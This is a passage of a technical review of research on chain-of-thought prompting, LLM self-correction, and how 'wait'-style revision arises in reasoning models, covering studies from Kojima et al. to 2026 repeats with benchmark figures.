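In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, four people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Guessing should score about 50%. Without the phrase, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% when the prompt ended in "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 53.8% when it ended in "The answer is". To get 12.8% by reasoning badly, a model would have to track the coin well and then give the opposite answer. Much more likely, the model often wrote something other than yes or no, which the scoring program couldn't use. The model scored almost the same on StrategyQA, the other yes/no test, with the same ending, which supports this explanation.

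The phrase therefore added 79 points to Coin Flip by one measure and 34 by the other, and even the smaller gain is large, from guessing to nearly 88%. On StrategyQA, however, scores rose 42 points by the first measure and fell 2 by the second. The phrase may only have got the model to write "yes" or "no", though a reader who saw only the first column of scores could easily conclude that it had taught the model to answer the questions. Kojima and colleagues concluded that the phrase gave no gains on commonsense tasks, including StrategyQA. Their arithmetic results hardly depend on the ending.

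### Sixteen phrases

Perhaps any extra text would have helped. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 openings on MultiArith, some of which encourage step-by-step work while others discourage it or are unrelated to the problem. They also published the model's response to the problem about Megan's candy after each opening.

| Opening | Accuracy on MultiArith | Megan's candy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% | 2 days |
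| First, | 77.3% | 2 days |
| Let's think | 57.5% | 16 days |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% | 2 days |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% | 8 days |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% | 4 days |
| No opening | 17.7% | 3 days |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% | 2.2 days |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% | 2.75 days |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% | 8 days |

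The irrelevant openings did no better than no opening, which rules out the idea that adding just any words helps. Even their few correct answers can be accidental. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days, then gave 2 when the second prompt asked for the answer, and the scoring program marked it correct. "Reach an incorrect answer" is a poor control, though, because a model that follows this instruction also scores badly.

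The result for "First," may be the most informative. It doesn't mention thinking and isn't an instruction, yet it came within 1.4 points of "Let's think step by step". Either could begin a worked solution. "Let's think" is less specific, and in Megan's case the model continued it with "about this in terms of days" and went straight to a wrong answer. Each opening is placed at the start of the model's own answer, so the model's task is to continue it plausibly. A natural explanation is that the model's training text contains many worked solutions, and a suitable opening makes it produce more text like them.

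When Kojima and colleagues gave the model worked CommonsenseQA questions as demonstrations for MultiArith, an arithmetic benchmark, accuracy was only 27.0%, against 88.2% with worked arithmetic problems. The prompt "Let's think", with no demonstrations, did better than the CommonsenseQA ones.

The result isn't trivial even under this explanation, because imitating the style of a worked solution isn't enough to get the steps right on a new problem. "Abrakadabra!" and "First," lead to different kinds of text, but comparing them can't show how the model produces each step.

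### A general ability to reason?

Because one phrase improved several large models on both arithmetic and other tasks, Kojima and colleagues thought the models were unlikely to be "simply memorizing" and had instead acquired a "task-agnostic multi-step reasoning capability".

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" argues, probably correctly, that the model had not memorised the answers. It reports that the data used to fine-tune text-davinci-002 ran to June 2021, before GSM8K appeared that October. The Coin Flip and Last Letters questions used randomly chosen names, so few of them can have been in any training text. A model could have memorised the general form of such solutions, but it still had to fill in the right letters.

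"Task-agnostic" is harder to defend, because "Let's think step by step" stays the same from task to task but the ability behind the answers may not. If a teacher writes "show your working" on every exam paper, pupils may do better in both algebra and chemistry without using a single skill for both. The scores aren't evidence of a single ability either. With the phrase, text-davinci-002 could follow a coin through four turns 91.4% of the time, but three objects through three swaps only 52.4% of the time, where guessing gives 33%. Three objects are harder to follow than one coin, so this gap doesn't refute a general ability, but any such ability would have to be rather weak.

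If models have a general reasoning ability that written steps bring out, steps should help wherever a question calls for reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* They went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from writing steps was 14.2 points for manipulating symbols, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

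Their own experiments with 14 models and 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This marker is slightly circular, because a model writes an equals sign when it calculates. The result shows that steps help when the model calculates, but it is less useful for predicting which questions will lead it to do so.

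Sprague and colleagues then separated planning from execution. They had models turn each GSM8K word problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. Then either the model answered directly from the program, the model worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. In many cases, having a plan accounted for little of the benefit. Working through the program step by step helped much more, and the interpreter usually did best. Chains of thought thus seem to help mainly by letting a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the intermediate results, which ordinary software does better.

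Many commonsense tests arguably don't require several steps, which would make them poor tests of multi-step reasoning. StrategyQA does require several steps, and 10 of the 14 models improved significantly on it. Six improved on MuSR, which includes long murder mysteries. But there was no overall gain on MuSiQue, whose questions also require combining facts. The evidence favours a narrower claim than "task-agnostic", namely that steps help when a task breaks down into small operations the model can already do and the hard part is keeping track of the results.

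Theoretical work by Tong and colleagues leads to a similar condition. They prove that the error on a task with written steps is at most a weighted sum of the model's worst training errors on the separate steps, and that the weight on a step rises steeply when the demonstrations leave that step ambiguous. Breaking up a task therefore helps if the pieces are familiar and clearly specified. Like their bound on few-shot learning, this is only an upper limit on the error and doesn't predict how well a model will do.

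### Models that write the steps unasked

The 2022 experiment needed a model that would answer directly unless prompted otherwise, and such models are now hard to find. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with their reasoning modes switched off or, for one model, set to the minimum. On open-ended mathematics questions, 99.7% of answers still contained at least one visible step of inference, so "Think step by step" could add almost nothing. On yes/no questions, only about 5% of answers contained such a step, and the instruction led many models to show steps again.

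The models also wrote steps more often where steps are more likely to help. On MMLU, responses from all four models with a breakdown by subject contained inference most often in science and mathematics. Lei and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-32B, on the same numerical questions rewritten in different formats. Its responses contained inference 37% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed answer was right, and 90% of the time when it had to produce the number itself.

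The phrase's effect can still be measured, but the result depends on what counts as an answer without steps. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave 36 models the original "Let's think step by step" and compared the results with two baselines. For the requested baseline, they asked for only the final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after 16 tokens, which leaves almost no room for steps.

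The most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points on the competition problems of MATH-500 by the first measure and 16.0 by the second. The two figures differ because the model replied at length to 79% of the questions even when asked for a bare answer. Across the 29 smaller open-weight models, such long replies were right 38.0% of the time on MATH-500, while forced answers to the same questions were right 17.7% of the time. The 2.7-point gain is therefore small mostly because the baseline replies usually included written steps too, and it doesn't show that such steps have stopped mattering.

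Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline and found that 16 left models free to write out steps in the baseline. Kojima and colleagues had started the answer with "The answer is", which is closer to forcing a direct answer, although they didn't cut the model off after a few words. The choice of baseline can change which models appear to benefit. Switching between the free and forced baselines reversed the order of about one pair of models in five. The choice also affects few-shot results. On GSM8K, five demonstrations with bare answers lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points when the models could write freely and raised it by 2.9 points when they couldn't. The demonstrations had cut long replies from 43.7% of answers to 4.0%.

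Ariel and colleagues note that forcing an answer, by starting a model's reply and cutting it short, can change the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to reasoning. Lei and colleagues forced answers from four models and saw accuracy on open-ended mathematics fall from 83.8% to 32.8%, but they scored only the first answer, even if the model later corrected it. A strict request for a bare answer lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The value of written steps probably lies between the figures from requested and forced answers, and it varies with the difficulty of the problem. On GSM8K, Qwen4-Max came within 6.1 points of its step-by-step score with no room to write any working. It may have solved most of these grade-school problems internally, or it may have seen many of them in training, since the questions have been public for five years.

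Worked examples have also lost their advantage over a zero-shot request for steps. In 2022, they raised scores on GSM8K by 8 points over such a request. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that they gave no improvement over it in strong models such as Qwen2.5. The examples may have given earlier models a pattern for writing out solutions that later models no longer need.

Long chains of thought aren't always the best use of tokens, either. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes reasoning models skip their long preliminary thinking and go straight to a solution. When a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right, the models did as well or better with this prompt as the number of attempts grew, and they used far fewer tokens. However, the solutions could still contain steps, and in practice someone has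 to pick out the right attempt.

Even part of the 2022 comparison is difficult to repeat on the newest systems. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator who wants a direct answer has to ask for one or write the beginning of the model's response.

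## Asking a model to review its own answer

The prompt "Let's think step by step" elicits reasoning before a model's answer. Asking the model to review its answer elicits more reasoning afterwards, but it tests whether the model can check its own work. A model that follows the logic of its own steps should be able to reread them, find a wrong one, and leave a sound solution alone, but one that only continues the text plausibly may list mistakes when asked for them, whether or not there are any. A successful review is some evidence of reasoning, but a failed one doesn't show that the model produced its first answer without reasoning, since people also overlook their own errors.

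In most experiments, the model answers a question, writes a critique of its answer, and then answers again with the critique in view. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5. The question was how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if Terry eats 2 yogurts a day and 4 yogurts cost $5. The model correctly worked out $2.50 a day and $75 in all. The next prompt told it to review the answer and "find problems". It replied that four yogurts last two days, which is true and again gives $2.50 a day, but it then multiplied that by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50.

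Self-correction is called intrinsic when the model critiques its own answer without outside feedback. Early results with self-correction looked good. Kim and colleagues reported that RCI improved results by about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonsenseQA. Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, did better than a single attempt on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine, which alternates between criticism and rewriting, improved results on tasks from mathematics to dialogue. Huang and colleagues argued that these improvements came from how the experiments were set up.

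### Oracle labels

RCI and Reflexion used oracle labels, the known correct answers, to decide which answers the model should review. It reviewed only answers that didn't match the label, so a review could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with up to two rounds of review, first with the labels and then without them.

| Model and test | First answer | Review with oracle labels | Two reviews without labels |
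|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. Someone who already has the answers has little need of the model, so the gains in the middle column don't reflect realistic use.

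The improvement may not come from correction either. Huang and colleagues don't estimate how much guessing could achieve under these rules, but we can calculate it for CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. If it had then guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two retries would have covered two of the remaining four options and corrected half of those errors, while four retries would have corrected them all. Two retries would therefore have added 12.1 points and raised accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with its critiques.

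GSM8K has no answer options for a model to try in turn, but GPT-3.5 ran at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at 1 a new attempt at the same problem often takes a different course and sometimes gets it right. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with oracle labels, any procedure with a fixed chance of correcting a wrong answer approaches 100% accuracy if it runs long enough.

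On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one review without labels, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its correct answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test are usually somewhat relevant to the question, so a model prompted to find problems can easily produce an argument for one of them. In one example, GPT-3.5 first answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would result in a puncture wound, the expected answer. On review, it wrote that fencers normally use blunted swords and changed its answer to "competition".

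### Equal cost and equal instructions

One round of review takes three calls to the model instead of one, and two rounds take five, so the fair comparison is with another method that uses the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's solutions and revise their own, with self-consistency, which samples independent answers and takes the most frequent. They ran the debate with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, where the original study by Du and colleagues had used 100 questions.

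A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate, in which copies of the model read each other's answers, reached 83.2% after one round (six responses) and 83.0% after two (nine responses). Self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers, reached 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine. Debate therefore beat a single answer but was less accurate than a simple vote among the same number of responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate is itself a kind of vote, in which the model tallies the answers.

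Huang and colleagues object that Self-Refine's review prompt supplied an instruction that belonged in the first prompt. In one of its tasks, CommonGen-Hard, the model has to write a coherent text using all of 20 to 30 given words, and the score is the share of those words that appear. The original first prompt did not clearly say that every word had to appear, but the review prompt asked which words were missing. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment, the score rose less, from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added an instruction to the first prompt to include "\*ALL\*" of the words. With that change, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

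### When a review pays

Whether a review raises the score depends on how often it does harm as well as how often it helps. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *b* the share of right answers that the review makes wrong, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it makes right. The accuracy afterwards is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

which is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *ab*. In other words, *c* must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times *b*. At a first accuracy of 50%, it is enough for *c* to be larger than *b*. At GPT-3.5's 75.9% on GSM8K, *c* has to be about three times *b*, and at GPT-4's 95.5% about 21 times.

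GPT-4 first answered 191 of 200 questions correctly. Even if the review had fixed all nine wrong answers, its score would have fallen if it had also changed ten correct answers to wrong ones. After the review, it scored 89.0%, a net loss of 13 correct answers.

A model's score can therefore fall after review even if the model has some ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. A reviewer that fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils only 4% of right ones clearly has some of this ability, yet it would lower a score of 95.5% by two points. "Cannot self-correct" can mean that a model has no ability to detect its errors or that its ability is too weak to raise its score at its level of accuracy. A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which is true.

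Yang and colleagues extend the same arithmetic to repeated reviews. If *b* and *c* stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches *c*/(*b* + *c*), whatever its starting value. For example, if *b* is 5% and *c* is 20%, the limit is 80%. After one review, a model that starts at 60% rises to 65% and one that starts at 95% falls to about 91%, and both keep moving towards 80% with further reviews. To test this, they set the initial accuracy of a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, at values from 0% to 100% by choosing which first answers to give it. Its accuracy ended up at the same level each time.

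They also found that asking "Are you sure?" lowered this model's accuracy on GSM8K. Under the theory, this happens because the prompt raises *b*, which brings the limit below the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction". That goes too far, because the theory doesn't determine the values of *b* and *c*, which depend on the model, the task and the prompt. If a review never spoils a right answer, the limit is 100%.

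### Sample sizes, prompts and temperature

Huang and colleagues used the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA sets only for GPT-3.5. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 on 200 sampled questions from each set, and used 100 HotpotQA questions for every model tested on it. When asked to "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation," GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question. On CommonsenseQA, it also got one fewer question right after two rounds of review. These results give no sign that reviewing helped, but they are hardly evidence that it did harm. Llama-2's fall on GSM8K under another prompt, from 62.0% to 36.5%, is far too large to be chance. Reviewing therefore didn't help any model tested, but the evidence that it made answers worse was much stronger for some models than for others.

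Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed failures of self-correction on the prompts and the temperature. They argued that "find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems, and that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can push a model towards changing its answer. They asked the model to verify whether the response "provides the most appropriate answer", and set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks its most probable token.

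The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 started at 75.92%, fell to 66.34% with the "find problems" prompt and reached 76.00% with the neutral one. Averaged over six datasets, GPT-4 fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with the "find problems" prompt and rose to 89.7% with the neutral one. A leading question therefore probably caused much of the harm that Huang and colleagues had measured.

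The evidence for an actual benefit is much weaker. The average gains of the four main models ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 points, and GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA was one question out of 1,221. Temperature also cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at a temperature of zero. Their default prompt for those two models was also fairly neutral, since it told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect".

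One of the smaller experiments by Liu and colleagues suggests where such gains come from. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it first answered without written steps. A review that encouraged it to reason before judging raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when it wrote out steps from the start. Liu and colleagues therefore regard self-correction as a relative of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the critique gives the model more text to draw on for its final answer. If so, a review may raise the score just by giving the model another chance to write out its working, even if it doesn't find a mistake.

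### Finding an error and fixing it

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice the error or because it notices the error but can't fix it. *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (Tyen et al., 2024) suggests that the models of the time often had the knowledge to solve the problem but couldn't tell which step had gone wrong.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. They found wide agreement that models can improve an answer when they receive reliable feedback, and concluded that the main difficulty is producing that feedback. They judged that no major study had shown a model correcting itself through prompts alone on general tasks under fair conditions, meaning that the first answer is the best the model can give with the information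 used in the review.

Several well-known studies failed this test. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained demonstrations with wrong labels, which its review prompts then corrected. In studies of toxic text, the first prompt often didn't ask the model to avoid harmful content. The RCI paper also reported a negative result without oracle labels, which attracted much less attention than its positive result.

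Kamoi and colleagues describe two main exceptions. The first is tasks whose answers can be split into parts, such as a list of politicians born in New York, where checking each name with a separate question is easier than writing the list. The second is tasks whose answers are easy to verify. In the Game of 24, a player has to combine four given numbers to make 24, which may take many attempts, but each attempt is quick to check. Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right one to begin with. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than finding it. An easy check doesn't always help, though. Kamoi and colleagues count writing a sentence with a few required words among the easily checked tasks, but on CommonGen-Hard, which requires 20 to 30 words, the review lowered a good first score.

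External feedback also works when it is reliable. For example, an error message from running the model's code gives the model new information. Kamoi and colleagues found that training helped too when there were enough examples, often more than 100,000. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after being trained to do so.

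*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that finding the error is not the only obstacle. It tested three models on 500 harder grade-school problems each. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 17% of them, or about five, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model made around 150 errors each and corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share. The paper suggests that a strong model's errors are deeper. Five corrections are too few to establish this, but it is plausible, because a better model has already solved the problems on which errors are easy to spot. If so, the break-even rule would be harder for strong models to meet, because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and also fix a smaller share of them. Review would have raised DeepSeek's score only if it spoiled fewer than five of the model's 470 right answers.

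In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, hints about where the error was made all three models worse, contrary to what Tyen and colleagues found. The paper recommends repeating this test with error locations marked by people, so its result doesn't yet overturn the earlier finding.

Models may also be worse at reviewing their own work than the work of others. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a finding by Tsui that models leave errors in their own output uncorrected but correct the same errors when someone else appears to have made them. It therefore recommends reviewing in a separate session, where the model doesn't see the text as its own.

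The benefit of having a different model review an answer looks small so far. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured how well reviewers found errors with the F1 score, which is high only if a reviewer finds most of the real errors and raises few false alarms. Models scored 27.1% when they reviewed their own answers in the same session and 28.6% when they did so in a fresh one. The best reviewer from a different model scored 32.3%, which was not significantly better than the fresh session, and the weakest scored 24.0%. All of these scores are low, so finding errors was still hard in October 2026, whether a model was reviewing its own answer or another model's.

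A model may review its work better when it has more than a single answer to go on. *VeriHarness* (2026) has a model make several attempts at a long task and then check the points where the attempts conflict. Each conflict gives the checker a specific claim to test, which is a narrower task than looking for any possible error. The checkers can also look up sources and redo calculations, so their success doesn't count as intrinsic self-correction.

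### Repeats on newer models

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Tie, Yuan and colleagues reran the early methods on newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with about 100 questions per dataset. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%. Asking for a chain of thought alone gave 92.0% with less computation. RCI hardly changed the score, and Reflexion without its external tools lowered it to 67.6%.

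The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score 25%. The first score was well below that, which suggests that many first answers failed because of something other than bad reasoning, such as their format, as happened with Coin Flip in the zero-shot experiments. Of the models that Tie and colleagues class as reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to its first score on most datasets, while QwQ improved on most.

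*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the 2023 design and uses more recent models. It sets the temperature to zero and uses no labels or tools. One of its tests, SAT, is an extreme case of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. The model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, such as "x14 or x19". With 19 variables there are 524,288 possible settings, but checking one only requires going down the list. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level academic questions. The table shows accuracy before and after review.

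| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
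| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The SAT results clearly contradict the claim that models cannot correct their own answers. All five models improved significantly, and they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro started at 97.0% accuracy, where review helps only if the share of wrong answers fixed (*c*) is more than 32 times the share of right answers spoiled (*b*). It still improved, because it fixed all of its errors and spoiled no right answers.

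Elsewhere, the models still changed many correct answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to 38% of its correct answers and corrected 20% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy fell slightly. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 changed nearly two-thirds of its correct answers to wrong ones but still gained 6.5 points, because 86.5% of its initial answers were wrong. Multiple-choice questions in HLE have at least five options, so guessing scores at most about 20%. A model that starts below that level can improve by changing its answers at random, so some of the gains on HLE may have little to do with finding errors.

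The gains on BBEH may also have come from letting the model write out its reasoning. The first prompt told it to act as "a precise short-answer engine", while the revision prompt told it that it could think step by step. Stav and colleagues checked that the review added no new information about the task, but the experiments with forced and requested answers showed that permission to write out steps can matter as much as information. They found that review helped most on the BBEH tasks that other models had rated as easy to check or as demanding a lot of reasoning. It raised the score by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a set of clues, and lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations. More room for steps would also help most on tasks that need reasoning, so this pattern can't show whether the model was correcting its first answer or just benefiting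 from the chance to work step by step. On HLE, where the first prompt did ask for steps, only two of the five gains were statistically significant.

Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with self-consistency, as they acknowledge. Their experiments show that reviewing an answer can improve it, but not that review works better than using the same amount of computation for independent attempts.

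The claim that models "cannot" correct themselves no longer holds in general. Current models can do so without help when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. The evidence for improvement is weaker on other reasoning questions, and neither of these repeat studies shows that reviewing an answer works better than taking a vote among an equal number of fresh answers. The studies also did not include the flagship models of late 2026. The experiment may be becoming less meaningful for those models, because a reasoning model can check and revise its work before it gives its "first" answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason Gemini Pro, the strongest model they tested, gained so little outside SAT.

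## Correcting errors in the course of an answer

Reasoning models often revise their work without being asked. Their long chains of thought contain many remarks such as "Wait, let me check that". These remarks may lead to real corrections, but they could also be a stylistic habit copied from text in which people correct themselves. If they are only a habit, "wait" should appear as often after correct steps as after wrong ones.

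### Rewarding revision

In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems. One problem required finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. The model multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. When told there might be an error, it replaced the 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, which gave 24 and then the correct answer, 3.

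Rewarding correct answers alone did not teach models to correct their errors. A model can earn the same reward by fixing a poor first answer or by giving its best answer first and repeating it, and in practice models learned to repeat. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed SCoRe, a training method with two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training, so the model can gain only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second score minus the first. This bonus is positive when the model fixes a wrong answer, negative by the same amount when it spoils a right one, and zero when it repeats an answer.

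Before SCoRe training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%, but after training it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of this change came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of problems on which this happened fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which the review fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe also did well when methods were compared using the same number of solutions, a comparison that multi-agent debate had lost. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gave a gain of 7.4%, and using half of the 32 for revisions before the vote gave 10.5%.

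*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question and earned a reward for a correct final answer and for following a set format, but not for revising its work. The training procedure subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 well-formatted attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If attempts that recheck a step are right more often, training therefore makes rechecking more common without any instruction to do so.

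During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Partway through, while solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again. The published excerpt ends before the answer, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped. DeepSeek also reported a sudden increase in the word "wait" and took it as a sign of a distinct change in how the model reasoned. But the increase came after about 8,000 of the 10,400 training steps, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and length both jumped at that point, so some of the apparent insight may have come from more room to write.

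### Where "wait" comes from

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested R1-Zero's base model on 500 competition problems and found that its answers already contained "aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. One answer included the passage "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent, but R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained one. The paper also gives a reason other than self-correction for the growing length of the answers. The training formula divided each attempt's score by its length, so a long wrong answer was penalized less per token than a short one, and wrong answers tended to get longer.

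In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models in which the word was almost absent, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one of the 18 models began to use "wait" with any frequency. One run raised accuracy from 10.8% to 91.4%, and that model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using the word when their developers fine-tuned them on other models' written reasoning.

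Reinforcement learning can strengthen or remove an existing habit, depending on the training recipe. OLMo-3, whose developers published every stage of its training, began using "wait" after a late batch of pretraining text that included chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then raised the word's rate from 4.9 to 12.4 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to begin its sentences with "Wait" and then applied their own version of reinforcement learning. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A sudden increase in "wait" is therefore poor evidence that a model has just learned to reason, and a model can become much better at mathematics without using the word. These counts don't measure how much revision took place, because a model can revise its work without writing "wait".

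### Inserted errors

Kou and colleagues tested whether the word "wait" has a function by preparing two copies of the start of a solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and letting OLMo-3 continue each. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the openings with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word therefore has some function, since the trained model writes it nearly three times as often after an error. But most steps in a typical solution are correct, so false alarms can still outnumber real ones. At the trained model's rates, if one passage in twenty contained an error, only about 13% of the "waits" would follow one.

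Noticing an error helps little if the model can't recover from it. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error, for instance by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text. In a second version, a different model wrote the opening. The table shows how often the final answers on GSM8K were right.

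| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

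Llama and Qwen recovered more than a third of the time, although their developers had not trained them to write long chains of thought. In one problem, a worker called Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The planted error changed this to 1.5, but Llama then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and recalculated. These recoveries support the view that reinforcement learning amplifies an ability that large models already have. QwQ's accuracy fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when the opening was in another model's words, which suggests that the ability can be tied to a style of writing.

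Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. An error like the one in Eliza's pay contradicts the question, so the model can find it by rereading, but a natural error often comes from a misunderstanding that persists when the model rereads.

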